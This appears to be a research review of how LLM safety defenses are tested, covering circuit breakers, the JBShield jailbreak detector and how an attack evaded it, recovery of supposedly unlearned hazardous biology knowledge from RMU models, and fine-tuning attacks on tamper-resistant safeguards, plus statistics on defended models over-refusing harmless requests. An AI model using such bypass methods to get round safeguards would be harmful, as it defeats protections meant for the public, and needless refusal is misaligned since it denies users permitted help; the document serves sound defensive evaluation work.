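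These figures could overstate or understate the threat. The attack still needs white-box access to find its prompts, and it uses the same grader to guide the search and score the result, so some apparent successes may merely fool the grader. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic sign of this in the examples they read, though the protected model often began to stutter late in its answers. But they had limited computing resources and scored only the model's single most likely answer to each prompt, so a patient attacker could probably do better.

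By October 2025, Nasr and colleagues had reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, using text prompts that a second language model wrote and improved through reinforcement learning. They checked the attacks by hand for grading errors. They group circuit breakers with defenses that train on known attacks, which is not quite accurate, since the method trains on harmful answers. That distinction was central to the original argument for the defense, but the attacks still succeeded.

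These results don't establish how much harder circuit breakers make an attack, but there is some evidence that they do make it harder. In a forum comment, Hughes discussed best-of-N attacks, which send many variations of a request until one works. Some defenses multiply the number of tries needed by the same factor, whatever success rate the attacker wants. Circuit breakers slightly changed the slope of the curve relating success to the number of tries, so the extra effort grows as the attacker seeks a higher success rate. Hughes called this "some evidence", and a small change in slope falls far short of what was originally claimed. Even a small change would still be useful in a system with other protections, such as a limit on how many requests one customer can send.

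### How much of the protection was refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Any defense that makes a model refuse more often will look more robust, so testing also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The critics tested circuit breakers on *OR-Bench*, a set of 80,000 automatically generated prompts meant to make models refuse harmless requests. Llama-3 refused 4% of the harmless prompts without circuit breakers and 38.5% with them, according to mikes. The original test used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and refusals rose by four percentage points.

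One of the critics later ran five models on both sets of prompts to explain the difference, and read many of the answers. On 200 WildChat requests, refusals rose from 5.5% to 9% with circuit breakers, much as in the original paper. Claude 3 Opus refused 20% of the same requests, but many of those refusals were over things like stories with copyrighted characters, and others were requests for clarification that the grader had counted as refusals. On the OR-Bench prompts, Claude 3 Opus refused only 9% and GPT-4o 1.5%, while the circuit-breaker model refused far more than any of the others. It seemed to react to alarming words. For example, it refused a plea for help getting Covid treatment because it included the phrase "without breaking the law".

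Another commenter asked whether refusing oddly worded, suspicious requests was a fault. For some products it may not be. The 38.5% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would be refused, because few people write like the benchmark. The WildChat figures come closer to that. The 38.5% does show that the model had become stricter about which requests it accepted. Some of the fall in attack success may come from this strictness, which a developer could get more simply by making any model more cautious. But word-matching can't be the whole explanation, because the model also caught harmful requests that contained no alarming words and harmful requests in French, as a commenter noted.

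### Reading representations instead of changing them: JBShield

A related kind of defense monitors the model's internal representations without changing them. Zou and colleagues tested a simple version, a small classifier that reads the model's activations at every token and stops the answer if it detects harm. Across five of the test conditions, the average attack success rate on Llama-3 was 6.8% with the better of two classifiers and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues noted that the attackers in this comparison did not know about the classifier and did not try to fool it.

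Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, developed a more elaborate detector. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracted one representation from the other in each pair, and extracted the single direction that best captured the differences. They called this direction the toxic concept. The same procedure on jailbreaks and plainly worded harmful prompts gave a second direction, the jailbreak concept, which seems to reflect a readiness to comply. The words closest to it were ones like "sure" and "yes".

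Zhang and colleagues proposed that a jailbreak prompt still activates the model's toxic concept, but also activates a jailbreak concept that overrides it. JBShield flags a prompt only if it scores above a threshold on both concepts. It then strengthens the toxic direction and weakens the jailbreak direction, which should make the model itself produce a safe answer. They tested JBShield on five open models against nine attacks and reported that average attack success fell from 61% to 2%. They needed only 30 example jailbreaks to calibrate it.

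The JBShield paper also tested an adaptive attack, a version of GCG that tried to weaken the toxic concept and enhance the jailbreak concept, and reported a success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. But according to *Revisiting JBShield*, the paper did not describe the attack's objective in detail, and no code for the attack was publicly available. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the 0% result was due to a strong defense or a weak attack.

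The re-examination found that the attack was poor. JBShield flags a prompt only if its toxic score and jailbreak score are both high, so an attacker has to lower only one. The researchers tested the parts of an attack separately on 100 HarmBench requests. Suppressing the model's tendency to refuse, without trying to evade the detector, succeeded six times, because JBShield flagged nearly everything else. Lowering only the jailbreak score evaded the detector but produced no harmful answers. Lowering the toxic score worked, and the final attack combined this with suppressing refusal. Every prompt it produced had a jailbreak score above the threshold, but almost none had a toxic score above the threshold, so JBShield let almost all of them through.

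The headline success rate of 53.4% covers only the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the original 100. The simpler attack on the toxic score alone succeeded on 50% of 94, which is also 47. By that count, the extra term for refusal made no visible difference, and Zhang and colleagues could have found the flaw by attacking one of their own two scores. The final attack still succeeded on 27 of the 100 requests (30.7% of the 88) when the part of JBShield that adjusts the model's representations was also running. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples did not help, and success stayed between 43.6% and 64.1%.

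*Revisiting JBShield* also proposes a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the model's representations align with the direction associated with refusal, at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then compares those numbers with those from ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, and flags any prompt that is far from both groups. The idea is that an attacker who suppresses refusal at one layer leaves an unusual pattern at the others.

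Against the attack that defeated JBShield, the new detector scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It caught all 164 attack prompts at a setting meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% of them at a setting meant to flag 1%. The researchers then attacked the detector with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

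That is a better test than most defenses get from their own developers, but it leaves gaps. The attacker had at most 600 steps per request and used most of them on average, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. The researchers doubt it, because an attacker has to suppress refusal and imitate a harmless prompt at once, and the two aims conflict. All the experiments used one model, and none used input embeddings. The new detector also did worse than JBShield on some older attacks, catching 58% of PAIR's fluent prompts where JBShield caught 77%. An attacker facing this detector would probably start with PAIR rather than a modified GCG, so the 7% measures resistance to only one family of attack. Researchers have also bypassed other monitors that read a model's activations, including some that use the same kind of distance measure.

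### Checks that would have exposed the weakness

The original results for circuit breakers already included some of the warning signs. On the protected Mistral model, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests and the embedding attack on 15.7%. PAIR has only black-box access, while the embedding attack is white-box. By the rule from image research that a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, the embedding attack was not working properly.

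The results for the unprotected models also suggested that the attack was unreliable. An attacker with no restrictions on the input should be able to defeat a model that has only refusal training, yet the embedding attack succeeded only 80.4% of the time on Llama-3 and 92.1% on Mistral. Testers should get the attack working reliably on the unprotected model before using it to test the defense. Otherwise, a low success rate on the protected model may only show that an already unreliable attack became slightly less reliable.

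Reading the failed answers would have helped too. Schwinn and Geisler noticed rows of x's in them and knew at once what to change. Failures like that come from the attack, so they aren't evidence about the defense. A basic routine would be to read a sample of failures, try another optimizer, several step sizes and several starting points, collect more than one answer per request, and raise the attack budget until the success rate stops increasing. Since training a protected model took 20 minutes, the attacks deserved at least as much attention as the training.

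The tester should examine the attack's objective just as carefully. If a search maximizes the chance of a certain opening, the tester should record how often the opening appears and how often a harmful answer follows it. If the opening appears often but harmful answers rarely follow, the search is optimizing the wrong target. The method of Geisler and colleagues did not exist in June 2024, but anyone could have tried other openings. For a defense that works on representations, the tester should also attack the quantity that the defense relies on. With a detector like JBShield, the tester should try to lower each score separately before attempting anything complicated.

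Averaging over attacks also hides weaknesses. The 3.8% for Llama-3 is a mean over ten conditions, one of which involved no attack. The image researchers advised counting a request as a success for the attacker if any attack works on it. That would have given at least 9.6%, the rate for the most effective single attack, and at most 38.4%, if no two of the ten conditions succeeded on the same request. For Mistral, the range is 23.3% to 97.8%. Zou and colleagues had the results for each request and could have reported the exact share.

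Over-refusal tests should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a defense is most likely to make mistakes on those. The retain set already contained some such requests, so the test needed new ones from a different source. Comparing the protected model with an unprotected model made equally cautious, for example through its instructions, would then show how much of the robustness came from the new method and how much from refusing more often.

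## Testing unlearning: whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A developer who has unlearned a topic from a model can claim that the model no longer answers questions on that topic or, more strongly, that the knowledge is no longer in the weights. Asking the model questions can support the first claim but not the second, because a model that has the knowledge but can't use it will fail the same questions as a model that never had it. Testing the second claim requires trying to bring the knowledge back.

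### The Harry Potter model

Eldan and Russinovich made the stronger claim in 2023 for "Who's Harry Potter". Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, describe how the method works. Eldan and Russinovich trained a second copy of the model further on the books, which made words specific to the books more likely in its predictions. They then compared the scores that the two copies gave to every possible next token, and calculated a set of generic scores:

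$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction therefore lowered the scores of tokens that the extra training had made more likely and left other scores unchanged. The researchers also replaced names and other telltale terms with generic ones from a dictionary. They then fine-tuned the original model to predict the generic tokens instead of the real ones. This changes what the model writes, but nothing in the training objective depends on whether the model still holds the information in some other form.

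Early tests of unlearning, including this one, relied on simple classification measures, according to Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Such measures can't cover every way a model might store and express a fact. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider set of tests in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, including asking the questions in another language, reading information out of the model's internal representations, and retraining the model. Łucki and colleagues report that reading out internal representations extracted the knowledge at similar rates from original and unlearned models.

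The retraining test is harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues retrained the model on the first three Harry Potter books, and Hu and colleagues point out that those books contain the answers to some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. A model that answers correctly after this training may have recovered knowledge it still had or learned the fact again from the books.

Hu and colleagues designed a test that separates recovering hidden knowledge from learning it again. They trained a Llama 2 model on Harry Potter material and unlearned it with Eldan and Russinovich's method. Then they retrained the model on passages from the same material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked a question about Hermione that required her name as the answer, the model supplied it more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning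 made the name harder to recover, so the method had some effect, but much of what it seemed to remove was still there.

### What RMU trains a model to do

Hazardous knowledge is a more serious use of unlearning. In 2024 Li, Pan and colleagues published RMU together with a benchmark for measuring it, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). RMU trains on a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text, and adds together a loss for each:

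$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\Big]}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\Big]}_{\text{retain}}.$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the model's internal representation of token $t$ at a chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the original model's representation of it, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ points in a random direction fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets its length. The forget loss is small when every hazardous token produces the same meaningless vector. The retain loss has the same purpose as in circuit breakers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses.

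The formula only requires the chosen layer to produce noise when a hazardous topic comes up. A model can do that by learning to recognize the topic, without losing any facts about it. In the 32-layer model that Li and colleagues released, RMU retrained only layers 5, 6 and 7, so any knowledge in the weights of the other layers was untouched. Łucki and colleagues found that the model was very sensitive to keywords. Once it detected a hazardous term, it distorted the representations of all later tokens in the prompt and answered in gibberish.

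WMDP measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, 1,273 of them on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. Łucki and colleagues scored whichever option the model considered most probable, even if the model would have refused to answer in conversation. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy $a$ gives

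$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4% on the biology questions, which corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers and guessing the rest. After RMU it scored 29.9%, which corresponds to knowing about 7%. With 1,273 questions, guessing would rarely score above 27.5%, so the model still did slightly better than chance. It may have kept a little usable knowledge, or some wrong options may be easy to rule out. RMU barely affected general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

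### Getting the biology back

Łucki and colleagues attacked the released RMU model and, for comparison, two models of their own. They trained one with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a general unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely. The other received ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous topics, using DPO. The table shows percentage accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

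| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimized text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 texts from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

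RMU did best on the first attack, in which the researchers translated each layer's representations directly into answer choices. But the other four attacks recovered more knowledge from RMU than from either of the other models. If a simple probe of a model's internals finds nothing, the knowledge may still be there in a form the probe can't detect.

To remove a direction, the researchers ran the same hazardous prompts through the original and the unlearned model and averaged the difference between their representations at each layer. This gave one direction $\hat{\mathbf r}$ per layer. As the unlearned model processed each question, they subtracted whatever part of its representation $\mathbf h$ lay along that direction:

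$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h - (\mathbf h\cdot\hat{\mathbf r})\,\hat{\mathbf r}.$$

The attack restored accuracy to 64.7%, which matches the original score within sampling error, without any training or change to the weights. Removing directions at only the three retrained layers was enough for full recovery. A single direction per layer can't contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's own weights. RMU was probably easy to attack this way because it pushes all hazardous text toward one fixed vector.

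Reaching 64.7% accuracy required the original model for comparison, which an attacker may well have, since Zephyr was already public. Without it, Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions by comparing the unlearned model's representations of hazardous and harmless text. Accuracy then reached between 52.5% and 54.6%, recovering about two-thirds or more of the accuracy RMU had removed.

A modified form of GCG produced the optimized text. Earlier tests had found standard GCG ineffective against RMU, but Łucki and colleagues warn that noise in the model's representations can make GCG fail whether or not the knowledge is gone. They changed the objective so that the search tried to make the model's representations match those of the original model, and they placed the text before the question to keep the model from recognizing the topic. Text optimized on only six questions raised accuracy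 across the whole benchmark to 53.9%. As with circuit breakers, the earlier GCG result depended on an objective that didn't suit the defense.

RMU's reliance on keywords was another weakness. Disrupting the spelling of the questions at regular intervals barely changed accuracy. But when the researchers disrupted it at the tokens that triggered RMU's noise, the unlearned model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions.

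RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training in four of the five attacks, although supporters of unlearning offer it as a way to remove knowledge that refusal only hides. NPO resisted the attacks better than RMU, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it removes knowledge more deeply, but it also lowered the MMLU score by six points. They did only limited tuning of their NPO and refusal-trained models, so the ranking applies to those versions.

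### Why the training data must not contain the answers

Fine-tuning is the most practical of these attacks for someone who has downloaded a model, but its results need more careful interpretation than those from removing a direction. Li and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning an RMU model on the entire forget set could restore its hazardous abilities. This doesn't establish that the knowledge was still in the model after RMU, because the model could have relearned it from the forget set.

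The ten texts in the table came from the retain set, which covers general biology and by design does not overlap with the hazardous material. Each was at most 1,024 tokens long, so the model made three passes over at most about 10,000 tokens. It then answered roughly 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten general texts could not have taught it that much specialized material, so nearly all of those answers must already have been in the weights, and the training made them usable again.

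These texts are still about biology, so "unrelated" is a little strong. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. They applied RMU and another method, LLMU, each to Zephyr and a version of Llama 3. LLMU trains a model to make hazardous text less probable while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original's. After up to 1,000 steps of training on the web pages, the four unlearned models scored between 65.7% and 72.7% on the WMDP biology questions. The two original models had scored 66.3% and 71.0%. In most cases, 100 steps were enough for full recovery.

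A large collection of web pages might happen to contain some of the answers, but ten short texts are less likely to, so the two experiments support each other. Hu and colleagues also showed that their relearning text alone could not supply the answers, by using it to train a model that had never learned the target facts. In two tests that required a missing keyword, this control model succeeded 0% of the time both before and after training. In a third, its ability to reproduce passages from a Harry Potter novel did not improve.

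They ran no such control for WMDP. Instead, they asked GPT-4 to write general background on the subjects of 15 questions and to remove anything that answered a test question. This safeguard is weaker because GPT-4 could miss an indirect answer.

They also varied the relearning text for a WMDP model that they had unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the hazardous text worse. The model scored 24.7% without relearning, 25.1% after training on gibberish, 43.8% after training on relevant background in German, and 47.8% after training on similar background in English. For this method, at least, the text had to be related to the subject to undo the unlearning, and an arbitrary change to the weights was not enough.

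A small experiment with names suggests why retraining on related text can restore unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. They retrained it on text that ended at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". Enough retraining brought "Mark" back in every test when the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, but never when the pair had appeared only once. The unlearning had made each name less likely but had left the link between them, so restoring one name also restored the other. Biology has many such links, and a harmless article about influenza mentions many of the same terms as a dangerous one.

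Deeb and Roger (2024) solved the same problem differently in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the unlearned facts into groups, retrained the model on some groups and tested it on the others. One of their datasets consists of questions about the years of world events, where knowing one date is usually little help in working out another. The attacker gets very helpful training data, in the same format as the test questions, but not the answers to those questions. According to Łucki and colleagues, RMU and two other methods failed this test.

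### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

A model's multiple-choice score can recover while the model remains useless to an attacker. Hu and colleagues found this when they ran a relearning attack on a model unlearned with RMU. They measured its accuracy on WMDP questions. They also removed the options from 70 questions, had the model write its own answers, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10.

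| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 0.31 | 1.89 |
| After relearning | 0.48 | 2.24 |
| After resetting the damaged layer and relearning | 0.40 | 4.84 |

Relearning restored most of the lost multiple-choice accuracy, but the written answers hardly improved. Most were still a single repeated token, much like the output before relearning. Hu and colleagues then erased the layer that RMU had altered and repeated the relearning. The written answers recovered most of their original score, but multiple-choice accuracy fell to 0.40, perhaps because the erased layer had also held something useful.

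A tester who checked only written answers and tried only the ordinary relearning attack would have concluded that RMU had worked. The multiple-choice score showed that the model still had the knowledge, and after the modified attack the model could give it in written answers. The modified attack requires knowing which layer RMU altered, but an attacker with the original model could find out by comparing the two models' weights.

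Written scores can also overstate how much knowledge an attack recovered. GPT-4 was judging how well each answer responded to the question, so a fluent but wrong answer may still score well. Łucki and colleagues found that some of their optimized prefixes made the RMU model talk normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that recovered the most knowledge, as measured by multiple choice, did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. So it's worth reporting both measures for every attack and having someone who knows the subject check a sample of the written answers.

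The format of the prompt can also change the result. Chat models are trained on conversations with markers around each turn, and Łucki and colleagues tested with and without them. One of their early refusal-trained models scored 28.7% with the markers and 46.8% without. Some optimized text worked in only one format, with gaps of up to 20 points. Testing in a single format can therefore miss knowledge that a trivial change would expose.

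### How much prompts alone recover

Doshi and Stickland tested what knowledge a person with only black-box access could recover. They put five solved examples from another subject before the question, replaced technical terms with common words, rewrote questions in other styles, such as poetry, and translated them into other languages. Their abstract correctly reports that such simple changes could raise accuracy more than tenfold, but that figure needs some explanation.

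Unlike Łucki and colleagues, they counted a model's failure to choose an option as an error, so accuracy could fall well below 25%. They also reported accuracy on only the questions the model answered. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of questions it answered. The table shows this calculation for two of their models on the WMDP biology questions, translated into Hindi, which worked best for both.

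| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when it answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with LLMU, English | 3.0% | 59.4% | 5% |
| Llama 3 with LLMU, Hindi | 37.4% | 48.6% | 77% |
| Zephyr with RMU, English | 14.6% | 39.1% | 37% |
| Zephyr with RMU, Hindi | 29.3% | 32.1% | 91% |

Most of the increase comes from the models answering more often. But the LLMU model's 37.4% is far above chance even with unanswered questions counted as wrong, so translation did expose knowledge that the method had hidden. The RMU model's accuracy doubled, but only to 29.3%, which is not much better than guessing and was the best result out of many prompts. None of the prompts came close to what fine-tuning recovered from the same model, so testing with prompts alone would have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone.

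### Whether RMU was broken

Li and colleagues claimed less for RMU than its name suggests. According to Łucki and colleagues, Li's group assumed an attacker with only black-box access. Fine-tuning, removing directions and deleting weights all require more access than that, so recovering the knowledge in these ways does not count as breaking RMU. Li's group had already recovered it by fine-tuning themselves. The black-box claim has held up reasonably well, at least against the prompts that Doshi and Stickland tried.

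The optimized prefix, by contrast, counts as a break. Li and colleagues had reported that RMU resisted GCG, a white-box attack, in their tests. Łucki and colleagues refuted that result with a modified GCG that used the same kind of access. The break affects only the claim about GCG. The results of the tests that read the model's internals held up when Łucki and colleagues ran a similar test.

This is arguably too lenient on unlearning. If a method only has to stop customers from getting answers out of a hosted model, a filter could do that without changing the model. The main reason to prefer unlearning is that it is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that a later jailbreak can't recover it. Łucki and colleagues judge it by that goal. RMU clearly fails their standard, under which no one should be able to recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data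 that has little or nothing to do with the hazardous knowledge.

Both judgments seem right. Li and colleagues were open about the limits of their method, and the fine-tuning results don't show that they misled anyone. But a company can't use RMU to justify releasing the weights of a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release. Even keeping the weights private may not be enough. As Hu and colleagues note, some companies let customers fine-tune models through an online service, and those customers could carry out relearning without seeing the weights.

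### What later methods achieve

By late 2024 the problem clearly went beyond RMU. Che, Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, tested eight ways of removing capabilities against a set of existing attacks. According to Łucki and colleagues, all eight were vulnerable, though to different degrees. The attacks were not designed for the particular methods, so some methods may have done better partly because the attacks were poorly suited to them.

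Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, tried to fix the weakness. They suspected that ordinary unlearning installs one mechanism that suppresses all the hazardous facts, so that retraining on a few facts disables it for all of them. Their method divides the facts into groups, for instance A, B and C. It first unlearns A while retaining B and C, then A and B while retaining C, and finally all three. The first stage should create a mechanism that affects only A, so later retraining the model on B should not disturb it.

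They tested this on WMDP using Deeb and Roger's approach, retraining on one group and measuring accuracy on another. They compared two kinds of retraining data, multiple-choice questions and the raw documents behind them. The table shows percentage accuracy on the second group for ordinary and layered RMU.

| Retrained on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, documents | Layered RMU, documents |
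|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A → C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B → A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| B → C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |
| C → A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C → B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |

Layering worked best against an attacker who had questions from group C and wanted the facts in group A, holding accuracy to 26%, about the same as guessing. With A and C swapped, the layered model was easier to restore than the ordinary one. Averaged over all six pairs, layering reduced accuracy from about 43% to 39% when the attacker used questions, but only from 47% to 46.5% when the attacker used documents. Layering mostly shifted protection toward the groups unlearned first. That could still be useful if a developer put the most dangerous facts in group A and an attacker could find only material from group C.

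Layering protected SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, more evenly. Average accuracy after retraining fell from about 51% to 42% with either kind of data. This is an improvement, but 42% is still far above chance. Qian and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 10% of accuracy on general knowledge, and they note that the method takes more computation and careful tuning at every stage.

They also didn't test retraining on unrelated data. Łucki and colleagues used this attack on RMU and restored 92% of the accuracy it had removed, using ten general texts. They suggest that layering might make related data no more useful to an attacker than unrelated data, but they offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't show how a layered model would withstand retraining on unrelated data.

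Some newer research still measures only whether the model answers. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, changed RMU's losses to depend on a representation's direction, not its length. They also adjusted the balance between forgetting and retaining during training. They scored models by multiplying a measure of forgetting on WMDP by a measure of general knowledge on MMLU, both corrected for guessing.

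The new method beat RMU on three of the four models tested, scoring 0.43 against 0.40, 0.33 against 0.30, and 0.35 against 0.28. On the fourth it scored zero. These gains are fairly small, given that the unmodified models already scored between 0.27 and 0.30 because they got many WMDP questions wrong.

Atil and colleagues cite the research on relearning and acknowledge that existing methods can be shallow, but they report no attempt to recover the knowledge from their own models. Their score would be the same whether the knowledge was gone or hidden. Because their method still pushes hazardous text toward a random direction, relearning would most likely work on it much as it did on RMU. Testing this would not take much computation, since fine-tuning on ordinary web pages took about 20 minutes on one GPU in Doshi and Stickland's experiments.

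## Testing safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A company that hosts its own model can patch or withdraw it after a new attack, but a company that publishes the weights can do neither. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TAR, notes that nobody can "unrelease" an open model, so a safeguard stays broken once someone breaks it. A test of such a safeguard therefore has to anticipate attacks that people will try months or years after release.

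Testing these safeguards also has to cover far more kinds of attack. Someone who fine-tunes a model chooses the training text, the number of steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), how that rate changes during training, and whether to train all the weights or only a few. No tester can try every combination. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and a claim about a model could do the same.

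### How TAR and RepNoise work

TAR has two stages. The first is an unlearning method similar to RMU, except that it pushes each hazardous token's representation toward its own random vector instead of one shared vector. Without the second stage, fine-tuning reverses this unlearning about as easily as it reverses RMU. The second stage is meant to make the unlearning last by simulating attacks during training.

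At each training step, the developers fine-tune the current model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. They measure how the attacked model behaves, then adjust the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, they look for weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

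where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The retain loss has the same purpose as in RMU, and the two constants $\lambda$ set the balance. For hazardous knowledge, the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is maximally uncertain about the next token of a hazardous text. For refusal training, it is low when the attacked model still prefers refusing to complying.

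Calculating exactly how a change to $\theta$ would alter the result of a 64-step attack takes too much computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues approximate the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They work out which adjustment would improve the attacked model and apply it to the original model.

The choice of loss made a large difference. Rewarding the model for keeping the attacker's error high made the error jump in the first few steps of the attack, but it quickly fell again. Rewarding uncertainty instead kept the error high throughout the simulated attack.

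RepNoise is simpler and uses no simulated attacks. It trains a model to turn its representations of harmful questions and answers into random noise at every layer, while a separate loss preserves ordinary performance. Rosati and colleagues, who developed it, reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that a high enough learning rate could defeat it.

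### The original tests of TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR more thoroughly than most developers test their defenses. They attacked their protected Llama-3-8B model with 28 fine-tuning setups, varying the data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and other settings. Most of the attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000, far longer than the 64-step simulated attacks used in TAR's training. The table shows percentage accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

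| Model | Before attack | Average after 28 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 58.2 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 57.7 |
| TAR | 24.0 | 31.3 |

Results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, with TAR averaging 27.6% and 29.5% after the attacks. TAR helped much less with refusal. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate on HarmBench averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for an ordinary refusal-trained model. RepNoise, tested on an older Llama model, averaged 74.5%.

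Two of the 28 attacks on biology knowledge succeeded. Both used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper acknowledged this and suggested that future work could easily fix the problem, since the developers had already patched another weakness by adding the attack responsible to those simulated in training. In a revised version of the paper, that attack, which combined hazardous text with ordinary text, raised accuracy to 58.7% on a model whose training had not simulated it, and to only 29.7% on one whose training had.

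This shows that TAR can be repaired, but it also raises doubts about the test. If protection against an attack depends that much on having simulated similar attacks in training, the most important results are for attacks unlike the simulated ones. Yet 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, according to Qi and colleagues, and training had also simulated attacks with that dataset.

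### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues first tested the RepNoise and TAR models that their developers had released, using the original code, data and settings. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. Here the seed determined the order of the training examples.

The original RepNoise test presented the examples in the same order every time, so it always gave the same result. With shuffling on, results varied widely across five runs. The published figures fell within the range of those runs, so the developers had reported their measurements correctly. But at two of the learning rates they had tested, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2 after the same attack.

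The re-test of TAR repeated three of the original attacks. The paper had reported accuracy on the biology questions near chance after two of them and about 45% after the third. In the re-test, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the model's accuracy before any unlearning.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and traced it to a fault in the software that loaded their training data, which ignored the seeds they had set and used a default one. The developers had meant to test TAR against unfamiliar attacks, but because of this fault, the test attacks presented examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used.

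### Why one seed is a weak test

Repeated fine-tuning runs help an attacker just as repeated prompts do. If an attack removes a safeguard in 30% of runs, a tester who tries once has a 70% chance of seeing the safeguard hold, while an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of removing it. The attacker needs to succeed only once, because the resulting model can be copied and shared.

A few extra runs still leave an attack's success rate uncertain. If an attack fails in all five runs, its success rate could still be as high as 45% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. With only three runs, all failures, the limit is 63%. These limits apply only to that attack with those settings, so they don't cover an attacker who also changes the settings.

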